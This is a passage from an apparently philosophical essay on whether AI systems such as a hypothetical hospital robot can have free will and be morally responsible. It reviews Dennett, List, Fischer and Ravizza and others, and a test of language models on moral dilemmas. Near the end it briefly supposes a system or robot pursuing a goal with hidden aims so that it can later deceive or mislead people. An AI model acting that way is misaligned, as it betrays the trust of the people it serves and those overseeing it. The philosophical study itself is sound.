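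Dennett thinks mechanical explanations seem incompatible with reasons partly because we usually look for them when something has broken down, and partly because philosophers choose short ones. One of his short examples is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. An experimenter once got a wasp to do this forty times, which showed that her apparent prudence was a fixed routine.

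Dennett accepts that every finite mechanism resembles the wasp to some degree, because its design cannot cover every situation. For people, this implies only that they are imperfectly rational, which is no surprise. A complete explanation of someone's behaviour might fill twenty volumes, but it would not show that the person had merely been following a routine like the wasp's.

Dennett aims part of this reply at Alasdair MacIntyre, who had argued that behaviour is rational only if some relevant consideration can influence it, and therefore that glands or other prior causes cannot determine rational behaviour. Dennett takes MacIntyre to require that a rational agent respond to *every* relevant consideration, which no finite mechanism could do. Strander, in *Tropism and Equivocation*, thinks this is a misreading and that MacIntyre more probably meant at least one, which is close to Dennett's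 own view that rationality comes in degrees.

Strander offers Dennett a better reply, which is that MacIntyre uses "determine" in two senses. Suppose we call a roll of two dice good if the total is more than seven. The total then determines whether the roll is good, and chance does not, but it doesn't follow that chance had no part in how the dice fell. In the same way, openness to relevant considerations can determine whether the robot's stop counts as rational while its circuits determine whether it stops. This helps Dennett because it works for simple mechanisms as well as complicated ones.

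Dennett also responds to the claim that one can argue with an agent but not with a causal chain. He points out that an argument changes the causal chain, since it sets air in motion, moves the listener's eardrums and alters her brain. For him, the crucial point in judging responsibility is whether inputs affect an agent as information or by short-circuit. If someone creeps up behind you and shouts "flinch, please!", you will flinch, but you will not be complying with a request. Dennett says the shout has short-circuited the intricate causal path that an explanation by reasons generally requires.

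An input can affect the hospital robot as information or by short-circuit, and both processes are mechanical. If a nurse tells the robot that the man is only resting and it drives on, her words have worked as information. If the vibration of a slammed door trips its power switch, the slam has worked by short-circuit. Dennett's test therefore requires more than reliable prediction, because it concerns the route from input to behaviour. This fits badly with the constitutive reading he defended later, on which such routes do not matter to whether a system has beliefs, and much better with the demand for effective inner states.

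### What Dennett adds before responsibility applies

Dennett denies that the intentional stance is itself a moral stance. A hunter can stalk a tiger skilfully by working out what it would be reasonable for the tiger to believe, and then shoot it without inconsistency. It is not a moral offence to dismantle a chess computer, or even a robot with which one has had long conversations. To hold something responsible, we must also take what Dennett calls the personal stance, which adds moral commitment and treats the thing as a person. He proposed conditions of personhood only in later work.

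In the 1973 article, Dennett says more about when a person is responsible, using the case of a surgeon who implants in Tom the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, someone at a party asks for the brother's name, and Tom is baffled and remembers that he was an only child. Dennett would hold Tom responsible for anything rash he had done because of the belief, since we expect rational people to examine their beliefs before they do anything important. In another version, Tom insists both that he is an only child and that he has a brother, and we excuse him because his rationality is so badly damaged. In a third, the surgeon has also implanted a childhood full of false memories, and we should excuse Tom if a reasonable person taking normal care would not have uncovered the fraud.

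These judgements are plausible, but they are hard to reconcile with Dennett's claim that adopting the personal stance is a choice and "not provably right or wrong". If he is right, one nurse could treat the robot as a person and another could refuse, and neither would be mistaken. The family of the woman who missed her medicine couldn't learn from either nurse whether the robot was to blame. Whether something is a fitting target of blame depends on what it is and what it did, and shouldn't vary with the purposes of the people judging it.

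In *Instrumental Intentionality*, first published in 1989, Lynne Rudder Baker argued more generally that Dennett's attempt to combine an instrumental account of beliefs and desires with physicalism fails, because his official theory conflicts with how he treats its key concepts. Dennett's article on responsibility contains a similar conflict. Officially, we choose the stance, but in practice Tom's responsibility depends on how badly the surgeon has damaged his reasoning and how well hidden the fraud is, and we control neither. Dennett's best defence is that such facts make the personal stance appropriate, and that we choose only whether to act on them. But then the facts ground the responsibility, and the stance is only a response to them.

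In *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, a Rhodes University thesis, Puttergill (1997) accepts that Dennett has reconciled mechanism with the intentional stance, but denies that people hold one another responsible from that stance. He says they use what he calls the folk stance, which relies on a different notion of rationality from Dennett's. He imagines two versions of a case in which Josephine smashes a priceless Ming vase. In one, she has an epileptic seizure. In the other, she wants the vase, knows she can never own it, and wants nobody else to have it. We blame her only in the second version, because her desire and belief helped cause her to smash the vase.

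This is a fair criticism of any inference from predictive success to responsibility. It is less damaging to the 1973 article, because Dennett can distinguish the seizure from the spite in mechanistic terms. The seizure, unlike the spite, bypasses Josephine's ability to use information. Puttergill also appeals to the intuition that responsibility must ultimately rest with the person we blame, so that blame is unsatisfying if we can trace the behaviour to earlier events beyond her control. That demand is much stronger than we need to distinguish the two versions, and it would threaten our responsibility for ordinary spite as well.

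### List's three conditions

If Dennett is right that the two kinds of explanation can coexist, the robot may have stopped for a reason even though its circuits determined the stop. But this does not show that the robot could have done anything else, so the worry about choice remains. List tries to answer it with a notion of free will taken from everyday practice. Judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character. List takes three conditions to be necessary and together sufficient for free will: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. An agent has causal control if its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

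List thinks that when we explain an action by an agent's beliefs and desires, we already assume that the agent had alternatives. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter compared several parties in light of his preferences and chose one on that basis. Without the other parties, the explanation would make no sense. Similarly, someone who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction wants to know why it drove on rather than stopping. List concludes that if the best explanation of a robot's behaviour requires us to assume it has alternatives, we have good reason to think that it does.

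Dennett sometimes argued that free will doesn't need alternatives. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to retract his criticism of the Church. We still regard his refusal as free. List replies that Luther was able to retract, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

List's conditions for free will leave out several things that people associate with it. He doesn't require consciousness, because he regards free will as something an outside observer can describe. He doesn't require unpredictability either. His friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he won't order it, but the choice is still his. He attributes free will to the whole system rather than to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute it to a person rather than to her brain.

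### Two circuit states, one state of the agent

List argues that a deterministic system can have several actions open to it because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

Let A be the state in which the robot represents that a man on the floor may need help and that urgent medicine is due upstairs. Many exact circuit states count as A. Two of them, m₁ and m₂, differ only in the last digit of one number inside the planner. Because the program is deterministic, from m₁ the robot always goes on to deliver the medicine, and from m₂ it always stops.

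| What we hold fixed | What the robot can do next |
|---|---|
| The circuit state m₁ | Deliver |
| The circuit state m₂ | Stop |
| The agent-level state A | Deliver or stop |

An action is possible relative to a description if at least one circuit state that fits the description leads to it. The robot has one possible action relative to its exact circuit state, but two relative to description A. This breaks no law of nature and needs no random event, so List can say that determinism at the level of the circuits is compatible with indeterminism at the level of the agent.

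The second possibility does not depend on missing information. An engineer who knows that the robot is in m₂ will still find that A is compatible with both actions, because this is a fact about how A is related to the program, however much anyone knows. A sceptic will suspect that the case is like that of a coin under a cup, which a player may say could be heads or tails until she lifts the cup and sees that it was heads all along. The coin case differs because the player's "could" reflects only what she has not yet seen.

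But facts of this kind are easy to find. "The die has left the cup" is compatible with six results, even if a physicist tracks every turn of the die, yet nobody thinks the die has a choice. Any sufficiently coarse description creates alternatives, so List needs a reason for taking the agent-level description seriously. He argues that the agent-level description explains the system best, whereas no good explanation of a die attributes desires to it.

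The difference between m₁ and m₂ causes more trouble. If the extra digit corresponds to nothing that the robot believes or wants, its reasons don't explain why it stopped instead of delivering the medicine. List's condition of causal control is also harder to meet, because A does not reliably lead to stopping and so is not the difference-making cause of the stop. If the digit does correspond to something the robot believes or wants, for instance because the planner registers in m₂ that the man isn't moving, then m₁ and m₂ are different states of the agent after all. A finer description will separate them, and each will lead to only one action, leaving no alternatives.

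List could reply that the two conditions apply at different moments. While the robot is in A, both actions are open. It then forms an intention to stop, and this intention makes the difference to what the wheels do. This reply removes the conflict but doesn't explain why the robot formed this intention rather than the other. If a stray digit determined the intention, the robot had no more control over its decision than if a random number had determined it.

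List's drink example suggests that he also uses a second notion of possibility. Suppose every brain state compatible with his preferences leads him to order something without alcohol. By the definition in the example, he can't order wine. Yet he says he has the capacity to choose otherwise, presumably because wine is on the menu and he could order it if he wanted it. This second notion keeps the options fixed and lets his preferences vary.

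It is close to an older compatibilist proposal that Watson describes. Under that proposal, a person could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. Critics object that she must also have been able to choose otherwise. For example, someone with a phobia about undressing might be unable to choose to undress, even though she would undress if she chose to.

Agent-level possibility is therefore more than ignorance of detail, because other cases of the same kind do go differently. But it doesn't give the robot an extra power in that corridor. If the engineers rerun its exact state with the same inputs and random numbers, it will stop every time. This may not matter for blame. If blame depends on whether the robot would have driven on had it learned that the man was only resting, then m₁ is irrelevant, and we need to know what the robot does when its reasons change.

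### The chess computer and the limits of the explainer

List therefore has to say when the agent-level description explains a system best, and he uses the chess computer as a case where it doesn't. We can describe the computer as considering the legal moves and choosing the one that scores best, or as following a fixed rule that determines the next board position from the current one. The second description involves no choice and, List thinks, explains the computer's behaviour equally well. He would attribute free will only where viewing a system as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily superior".

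However, the robot's planner follows a fixed rule too. For any text, it gives a probability to each possible next word, and once the random numbers are fixed, it gives a single next word. So following a rule can't be what excludes the chess computer. Saying that the chess computer's rule is easier to state doesn't help either. Nobody can write out every chess position, and the short way to state the rule is that the next position results from the highest-scoring move, which brings back the goal that the description was meant to eliminate. List concedes in a footnote that someone might make this objection.

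He adds that if an AI system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, we can treat it as we treat people. But whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is explaining. In his 1973 article, Dennett notes that designers of early chess programs could beat their own machines by exploiting design flaws they knew about, while outsiders had to take the intentional stance. If free will depended on what people could explain, a robot could lose its free will because engineers had invented a better tool for reading its circuits, even though the robot itself had not changed.

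Bennett lists several justifications for explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants even when there is a deeper chemical explanation. One is that we often don't know the chemical explanation. If that were List's justification, free will would depend on the explainer's limits. Bennett's preferred justification, the unity condition, does not have this result. Someone who knew every circuit state that makes the robot stop could still fail to notice that somebody needed help in all these cases, so she could learn something new from the explanation by reasons.

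List can adopt this standard, since when he discusses causal control he asks which explanation is more accurate, informative and economical, not only which one we are able to use. But the standard may not exclude the chess computer, because its moves in countless positions are also alike in improving its chances of winning. List could then allow the computer a very narrow kind of free will. That alone would not make it morally responsible, because he holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. He thinks non-human animals, for example, arguably lack the required moral cognition even if they choose freely.

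### Voyager, Spitenik and a critique of List

*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies List's conditions to AI agents that add memory, planning and execution units to a language model. These units let the agents set their own goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics in response to feedback. Martela combines List's theory with Dennett's intentional stance and calls the result "functional free will".

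Martela's two cases are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he concludes that both seem to meet all three conditions for free will, because we can't understand or predict such agents without assuming they have it. He thinks the result applies broadly to the language-model agents now available.

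Voyager can support this conclusion better than Spitenik can, because it exists and researchers can investigate whether its stored goals make a difference to what it does. Spitenik is an imaginary drone that works as its inventor stipulates. It can show what would follow from List's conditions, but it is no evidence that any real drone meets them. The claim that we *need* to assume free will is also ambiguous. It may mean that people can't currently do without the assumption, or that even a complete account of the circuits would leave something out. Only the second claim, if true, would show that the agents' freedom doesn't depend on our limits.

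Martela agrees with List that free will is not sufficient for responsibility. Yet the university's account suggests that moral responsibility may shift from an AI's developers to the AI itself. Meeting List's conditions would not cause that shift, since Martela says that AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one into it.

Philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran argue, in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, that List has confused free will with something more modest. They distinguish three levels:

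- Functional autonomy is the flexible pursuit of fixed goals without human intervention at the time.
- Strong free will adds the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values, which they think requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt.
- Moral responsibility adds sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

They place all current AI systems at the first level, and they think List's conditions describe only that level. They fear that using the term "free will" for this level helps developers evade blame by saying that the system made the decision.

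That danger is real, but List's account doesn't justify the excuse. He explicitly separates free will from responsibility, and engineers would still have a duty to test even a fully responsible robot. Causal control requires higher-level states to be difference-making causes, so the Sharif critique is also wrong to accuse him of treating them as convenient summaries with no causal power.

The critique's argument about consciousness is weaker than its argument about goals. The critique cites experiments in which people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious, and in which emotions such as guilt and pride mediate this link. These experiments show how people use the concept of free will, but people could be wrong about what free will requires. The argument about goals is stronger because List's three conditions leave out the ability to revise one's goals. A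 robot could meet all three while very flexibly pursuing a goal it could not question.

### The account under each reading of the stance

How much List's account achieves depends on what makes an attribution of belief true. On the instrumental reading, talk of the robot's options, like talk of its beliefs, may be useful but is not literally true. In that case, neither the robot nor the nurses have free will. We could still take Dennett's personal stance toward people, but no facts about agency would make it appropriate.

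On the constitutive reading, the agent-level description of the robot is true as long as it predicts well across enough situations. If that description leaves both delivering and stopping open, then both were open, and no discovery about the circuits could show otherwise. This answers Malcolm completely, but it has the serious drawback that a robot that looked up its responses in a vast table would have the same options as one that weighed them.

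List favours the indicator reading, which makes his conclusion less secure but more interesting. On this reading, engineers can intervene on the robot's internal states to test whether any of them represent its options and affect what it does. If some do, a complete account of the circuits will not explain away the robot's choice, because it will include how the robot chose.

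## Responsibility as responsiveness to reasons

Suppose the robot would have driven on if a nurse had told it that the man on the floor was only resting. Then its stop depended on his apparent need for help. Many compatibilists think that responsibility requires this kind of dependence but not an open future. If they are right, the case for holding the robot responsible could rest on how the process behind the stop would respond to different reasons, and it may not need premise 2, which infers acting for reasons from successful prediction.

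### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, they propose, as a first approximation, that an agent has guidance control when an action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is weakly responsive to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. They then argue that weak responsiveness is not enough and replace it with moderate responsiveness. Whether a mechanism designed by engineers can be a robot's own is a separate problem, so we assume for now that the planner is the robot's own mechanism.

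Guidance control, unlike regulative control, does not require that the agent could have done something else. Suppose again that the planner stopped the robot, but the obstacle rule would otherwise have cut the power half a second later. The robot could not have driven past the man, so it lacked regulative control. It may still have had guidance control, which for Fischer and Ravizza depends only on the mechanism that actually operated. To apply their test, we keep the planner running, ignore the obstacle rule, and ask what the planner would have done if the reasons had been different.

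The answer can show three degrees of responsiveness. A sufficient reason here is one strong enough to settle what the agent should do.

- A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason and acts on it.
- It is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would do otherwise for a sufficient reason.
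- It is moderately responsive if it regularly recognises reasons, including some moral ones, and would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

Strong responsiveness is too much to require, because it would excuse everyone who acts against their better judgement. We blame a doctor who knows that she should finish her notes tonight but watches television instead, even though she fails to act on a reason she recognises. Weak responsiveness isn't enough, because a single sensible response may be a fluke. Someone might treat a ticket price of £1,000 as a sufficient reason to stay at home, but not a price of £2,000. He responds to one reason, yet he seems not to understand what makes it a reason.

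Fischer and Ravizza separate receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. They require much more receptivity than reactivity. In their view, a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any, so an agent who fails to do so can still be blamed. But recognising one reason doesn't show that an agent can recognise others, so the agent's judgements about what counts as a reason must form a pattern that an observer could understand. Some of those reasons must be moral, since a young child may respond sensibly to rewards and threats without any idea of what people owe each other.

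### Ten scenes in the corridor

Suppose that on a later evening the robot drives past a woman who has fainted, and her family blame it. Engineers check whether it had guidance control by testing the same planner in ten other scenes, each with sufficient reason to stop. In this example, the planner counts as recognising the reason if it registers that someone needs help and ranks stopping above driving on.

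| Scene | Clothing | Is the robot running late? | Does it recognise the reason? | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man lies unconscious | Green gown | No | Yes | Yes |
| A woman is bleeding after a fall | Green gown | No | Yes | Yes |
| A child holds a broken arm | Green gown | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man calls out for help | Green gown | No | Yes | Yes |
| A woman lies unconscious | Blue jumper | Yes | Yes | No |
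| A man has a seizure | Grey suit | Yes | Yes | No |
| A visitor clutches his chest | Black coat | Yes | Yes | No |
| A nurse has slipped and can't get up | White uniform | Yes | Yes | No |
| A boy is struggling to breathe | Red shirt | Yes | Yes | No |
| A man sits silently, having a stroke | Brown jacket | No | No | No |

The robot recognises the reason in nine scenes and acts on it in four. In the other five, its planner rates stopping as the better option but then sends the wheels a command to keep moving. Such a gap is plausible, since one language model that Dhoot and colleagues studied often followed hints it had just judged to be wrong.

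The robot is not strongly responsive, which would require ten stops. It seems moderately responsive, because the nine cases it recognises form an understandable pattern and a single stop would have been enough to show reactivity. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, it had the control that blame requires when it drove past the woman, much like a person who knows what he should do and doesn't do it. They set no minimum number of recognised cases, however, and nine would not have been enough if the robot had, for example, recognised broken left arms but not broken right ones.

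Alfred Mele argues that they require too little reactivity. He imagines a man whose fear of open spaces is so strong that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man can react to one sufficient reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing a wedding next door. Similarly, if the robot would stop only when the whole ward was burning, we would probably think it was unable to stop for the woman, not merely that it failed to.

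The last scene raises a different problem. The robot misses the stroke because the man is sitting upright and says nothing. If this had been the real incident, the robot would still have passed the test because of its record in the other scenes, even though it could not have recognised the reason that mattered. Critics of Fischer and Ravizza have raised the same objection using human cases. One could answer it by also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the particular reason it ignored.

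Consider another robot that stops whenever its camera detects a green hospital gown and responds to nothing else about people. In the ten scenes it makes the same four stops, but it isn't receptive at all, because nobody's need for help affects it. The engineers would see the difference if they changed only the clothes. The robot would drive past an unconscious man in a blue jumper even with time to spare, and it would stop for a gown on a hook.

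The five scenes in which the better robot recognises a reason but drives on are harder to interpret. Both robots keep driving, so we can't detect receptivity, the more demanding part of the test, from whether a robot stops. With a person, we would look for hesitation or ask her about it afterwards. With the robot, we could check whether it radios a nurse as it passes or whether its planner writes that someone needs help. The engineers could also examine the planner's internal states. This evidence is useful, but it has the weaknesses already described for stated reasoning and probes.

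### Whether recognising a reason requires belief

If responsiveness is just a fact about how a mechanism would behave, a robot could have it whether or not it had beliefs. On this view, the planner recognises that people need help if, across many kinds of scene, it enters a certain state that favours stopping when people need help. Engineers could establish this from the design stance.

Human skill gives this view some support. A nurse who catches a patient as he starts to fall has no time to think about what she ought to do, yet she responds to his need and deserves credit for it. The view also needn't imply that every useful device is responsible. A smoke alarm goes off when there is good reason to leave the building, but it has only one response, can't weigh that reason against others, and also goes off for burnt toast.

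The lookup table is harder to exclude, because it would do well in all ten scenes and any others the engineers devised. If responsiveness depends only on what a mechanism would do, the table is as responsive as a working planner, just as, on the constitutive reading, it has the same beliefs.

There are two further grounds for thinking that recognising a reason already involves something like belief. First, many features of a scene correlate with need. If engineers replaced the green-gown rule with one about posture, stillness and the absence of staff, the robot would stop for nearly everyone who needed help. To decide whether it recognised their need or merely detected these signs, we would have to know what its internal state represented, not only when that state occurred.

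The other concerns mistakes, such as when the robot stops for an electrician who is only reaching for a socket. Judged only against the facts, the stop is a failure of responsiveness, because there was no sufficient reason for it. But a porter who made the same mistake would have responded reasonably to how things seemed to him. We can't say the same of the robot unless the situation seemed a certain way to it, at least in the sense that it represented the scene that way.

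A defender of the behavioural view can accept much of this and still avoid the word "belief". The test requires a state that represents someone's need, can be weighed against other considerations, and makes a difference to what the robot does. This is close to the revised premise 2, which requires states representing reasons to be difference-making causes of the action. An account based on guidance control therefore need not claim that successful prediction is enough, but it must still address what happens inside the robot.

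### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no machine could pass even a modest test of this kind. They were opposing autonomous weapons, which they thought nobody should deploy because such weapons cannot reason morally. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, quotes the core of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

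1. To act for a reason, an agent must either have a suitable belief and desire or take some consideration to be a reason.
2. Both of these require attitudes such as belief or desire.
3. AI has no such attitudes.
4. So AI cannot act for reasons, and therefore cannot act for the right reasons.

Most of the philosophers in this debate would accept something like the first two steps, but they disagree about the third. Purves and his co-authors support it by saying that an AI produces automated responses, entirely determined by the list of rules it is programmed to follow. This does not describe the hospital robot well, since its planner learned from text and nobody wrote a rule about fallen patients. If determinism is true, the objection that an AI's responses are determined applies equally to people.

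They also hold that nobody can program moral deliberation, because morality does not reduce to a code. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that this is a problem with one way of building machines. A machine that did not work from a moral rulebook could avoid it.

If beliefs and desires are dispositions to behave in certain ways, as many philosophers think, a machine that behaves enough like a person could have them. Bernáth therefore takes Purves and his co-authors to be relying on a different assumption, that recognising a reason is never automatic and requires conscious awareness of such things as a child's suffering. On this interpretation, a robot without consciousness could not recognise the man's need as a reason, however well its internal states represented that need.

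The conclusion about the *right* reasons matters even to someone who rejects the argument. Suppose a hospital robot stops for fallen patients only because its software represents stopping as a way to protect the hospital from lawsuits. The robot acts for a reason, perhaps a sensible one, but we wouldn't praise it for kindness.

### Semler and Bernáth on consciousness

The consciousness in question is phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. For example, someone who touches a hot stove feels pain as well as pulling her hand away. Semler distinguishes this from access consciousness, in which information is available for memory, reasoning and other mental processes. She thinks a moral agent needs access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness.

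She imagines a team that can give a robot every sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and argues that the robot could have four capacities central to moral agency. The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People have many of these without feeling anything in particular, as when they believe that Switzerland is a country or want a marker to write on a whiteboard.

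The robot could also have moral concepts. It wouldn't know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and that causing pain without good reason is wrong. Raffaele Rodogno compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind person who identifies colours with a device. He thinks she can't fully grasp the concept of red, because she misses its connections with moods. Semler answers that she has the concept anyway, and could learn about those connections from other people.

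Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities and illustrates two of them with Aleks, who could get home quickly by a path on which he would injure a bystander. He is sensitive to moral considerations if he notices that he would injure the bystander, and he recognises a moral reason if he counts this against taking the path. The third ability is to change one's decision in response to such reasons. Semler calls this "regulative control", though she does not mean what Fischer and Ravizza mean by the term. A person who has trouble reading faces might know that pain matters and still fail to notice it. The robot that misses the silent stroke could be in the same position.

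Moral understanding, the last of the four capacities, includes being able to explain why an action is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. Carissa Véliz objects that one must have felt some pleasure and pain to understand why they matter. Semler doubts that experience carries over so easily. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach someone what depression is like, and people can see why it would be wrong to torment an octopus although they cannot imagine being one. But all of Semler's examples involve conscious people, so they don't show that understanding could exist without any experience. She admits that her argument is partly speculative and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

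Bernáth gives two reasons why consciousness does matter. First, people who blame a wrongdoer typically want her to feel guilt or remorse. He imagines someone who agrees that she acted badly and promises to improve, but feels nothing. We would wonder whether there was any point in blaming her instead of explaining what she did wrong. Sparrow had similarly asked how anyone could punish a machine. Second, people know from experience how much suffering neglect can cause. He thinks an unconscious care robot could follow the rules of good care without any idea why they were good.

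He does not claim to have proved that unconscious machines could never be responsible. His conclusion is that nobody has yet given a strong enough argument that they could be. His main target is what he calls the Extension Argument, which he finds in work by Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage:

1. There is no deep difference between people and highly developed unconscious machines that matters to moral responsibility.
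2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to attribute responsibility to either by looking at the overall consequences.
3. It could turn out that attributing responsibility to unconscious machines has good consequences overall.
4. If attributing responsibility to a kind of being has good consequences overall, beings of that kind are responsible.
5. So it could turn out that unconscious machines are morally responsible.

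Bernáth thinks the first premise fits badly with the others. Its defenders appeal to science to dismiss the widespread conviction that consciousness matters to morality, then rely on much more controversial moral convictions about consequences. He also doubts that we could ever establish the overall consequences of such a large change in moral practice. The final premise has a simpler weakness, since blaming a scapegoat might calm frightened people in a hospital without making him responsible for what happened.

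This is a strong case against Dennett and Hage, but it has little bearing on Semler's argument, because she doesn't appeal to consequences. Her view contradicts Bernáth's claim about moral understanding, and neither of them has proved the point. Semler concedes that some practices, such as praising a machine to make it happy, would be out of place if the machine felt nothing. But she thinks the machine could still be *praiseworthy* if it helped a stranger because helping was right.

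The central question is whether an agent must be able to be hurt by blame to be a fitting target of it. If blame is essentially an attempt to make someone suffer remorse, an unconscious robot is not a fitting target. But the robot could deserve blame without feeling anything if blame is essentially a judgement that an agent ignored moral reasons it was able to recognise and act on. Guidance control fits the second conception better, although Fischer and Ravizza were writing about people and didn't need to separate the two.

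Even if Semler is right, no existing robot need be responsible, because she assumes that her robot has beliefs and desires. She also says that simple chatbots are not moral agents. Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, likewise denied that the systems of the time met the conditions for responsible agency. She thought that future ones might learn to act out of real regard for others, which would justify attributing minimal responsibility to them.

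### A test of moral reasoning in language models

Some researchers have tried to test whether language models respond to moral reasons. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Morgan Porter (2024) gave four now-outdated models a dilemma in which a self-driving car had to kill either its passenger or two pedestrians. Each model scored both outcomes from −100 to +100 and chose between them. Porter removed randomness from the models' outputs, so the same input always produced the same answer.

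All four models chose to sacrifice the passenger. When Porter said that the passenger was the model's mother, all four chose to kill the pedestrians instead. She then increased the number of pedestrians to find the point at which each model would sacrifice its mother, and repeated this with imaginary friends who watched and commented on the decision. Finally, she asked the models to review their choices for inconsistencies.

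| Model | Pedestrians needed before it sacrificed its mother | Pedestrians needed under pressure from friends | Did it disagree with any earlier decision? | Did it propose to change its principles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 | Yes | No |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 | No | No |

Porter concluded that the models showed key features of the free will that compatibilists describe, including rational deliberation and responsiveness to reasons. Their answers did depend on details of the story, and raising the number of lives at stake eventually changed every model's choice. But Porter's test was that her hypothesis would fail if the decisions stayed the same whatever she changed. The robot that stops for green gowns would also pass that test, because its behaviour changes with its input.

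Some of the changes count against responsiveness. It is hard to see how the presence of a few friends could give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a reason to let 25 times as many people die. All four models found inconsistencies in their answers when Porter asked them to look, which suggests that they had not answered from a settled view of what mattered. She also describes the models as experiencing "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their values. Her evidence is what they wrote when asked about dissonance. Since a language model has no mother, the models may have been answering as characters in a story.

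A better experiment would vary the moral reasons independently of the wording and social setting. A responsive model should change its answer when the reasons change, but not when only the wording or setting does. To study receptivity and reactivity separately, researchers would also have to compare what a model judges to be right with what it does when it can act.

### Commitment under changing conditions

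Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test that relies less on a model's statements. He accepts that responsible agents respond to reasons, but thinks it is unclear which part of an AI system counts as the relevant mechanism, or how to tell whether it is sensitive to reasons. For example, the robot's mechanism could be the planner alone or the planner together with the camera software and the motor controller, and which one we choose could affect whether the robot passes Fischer and Ravizza's test.

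Fleig-Goldstein therefore looks for commitments to norms. He holds that a system is committed to a norm if and only if it changes its strategy when its limitations change, so as to keep doing as well as it can. He calls this a meta-reflective capacity, though it doesn't involve thinking about one's own commitments. Following a norm is not enough for commitment, since a system might follow it by accident or only in easy conditions. Perfect obedience isn't necessary, because people break norms to which they are sincerely committed.

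Suppose the robot's goal is to get help to people who need it. Engineers could dim its camera and see whether it starts to rely on its microphone, or block its radio and see whether it goes to find a nurse. They could also remove a limitation, for instance by giving it a map of where staff are working, and see whether it uses the map. The conditions under which it stops adapting are the limits of its commitment to that goal.

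These bounds allow some comparisons of commitment. A robot that fails to help only in darkness is more strongly committed to helping than one that also fails when it is running late. If one robot fails only in darkness and another only when it is running late, neither has the stronger commitment by this measure, because neither set of bounds contains the other.

Fleig-Goldstein finds weak commitments in language models. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 when falsely corrected, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. He takes this as a sign that GPT-4 had a limited commitment to getting things right. By contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another. These systems are now old, and the examples mostly concern accuracy, so they are weak evidence about commitment to moral norms in current models.

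Fleig-Goldstein judges the robot that stops in four scenes out of ten differently. Fischer and Ravizza require only one case in which it acts on a sufficient reason, while Fleig-Goldstein asks why it fails in the others and what it could do about those failures. If the robot fails because of a limitation it could not reasonably overcome, such as its inability to see in the dark, the failure is excusable and the robot is not to blame. If it could learn to stop even when it is late, the failure is blameworthy but forgivable. If it keeps driving past people however often staff correct it, it isn't competent enough to be accountable.

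Oddly, this means that the most incorrigible wrongdoers escape blame. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, and says that we may still confine such agents or take away their privileges to exclude them, but not because they deserve to suffer. This seems reasonable for a robot, which the hospital would take out of service. It is harder to accept for a person who understands exactly what he is doing and refuses to change.

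His account also counts very many things as having commitments. He allows that a toaster that orders more bread when it runs out is committed to making toast, and even that a stream flowing around obstacles may have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. He denies that either is responsible, since responsibility requires strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. But his permissiveness makes it doubtful that the capacity he describes is enough for the kind of commitment that matters to blame, which seems to involve accepting a norm as well as persisting towards a goal.

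A further problem is that a committed system can have hidden aims. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system that recycles only to win people's trust, so that it can later mislead them, still has a limited commitment to recycling. Likewise, a robot that persistently gets help to patients as part of a plan to deceive the hospital would be committed to helping, but it would not be acting for the right reasons.

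The tests still reveal more than the ten scenes because engineers change the system itself. If they deleted part of a lookup table, the table would have no other way to find a good response, while a flexible planner might adapt. But passing the tests shows only what the robot can do. It could pass all of them and still have stopped beside the man because the obstacle rule cut the power first.

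## Whether a designed system's reasons are its own

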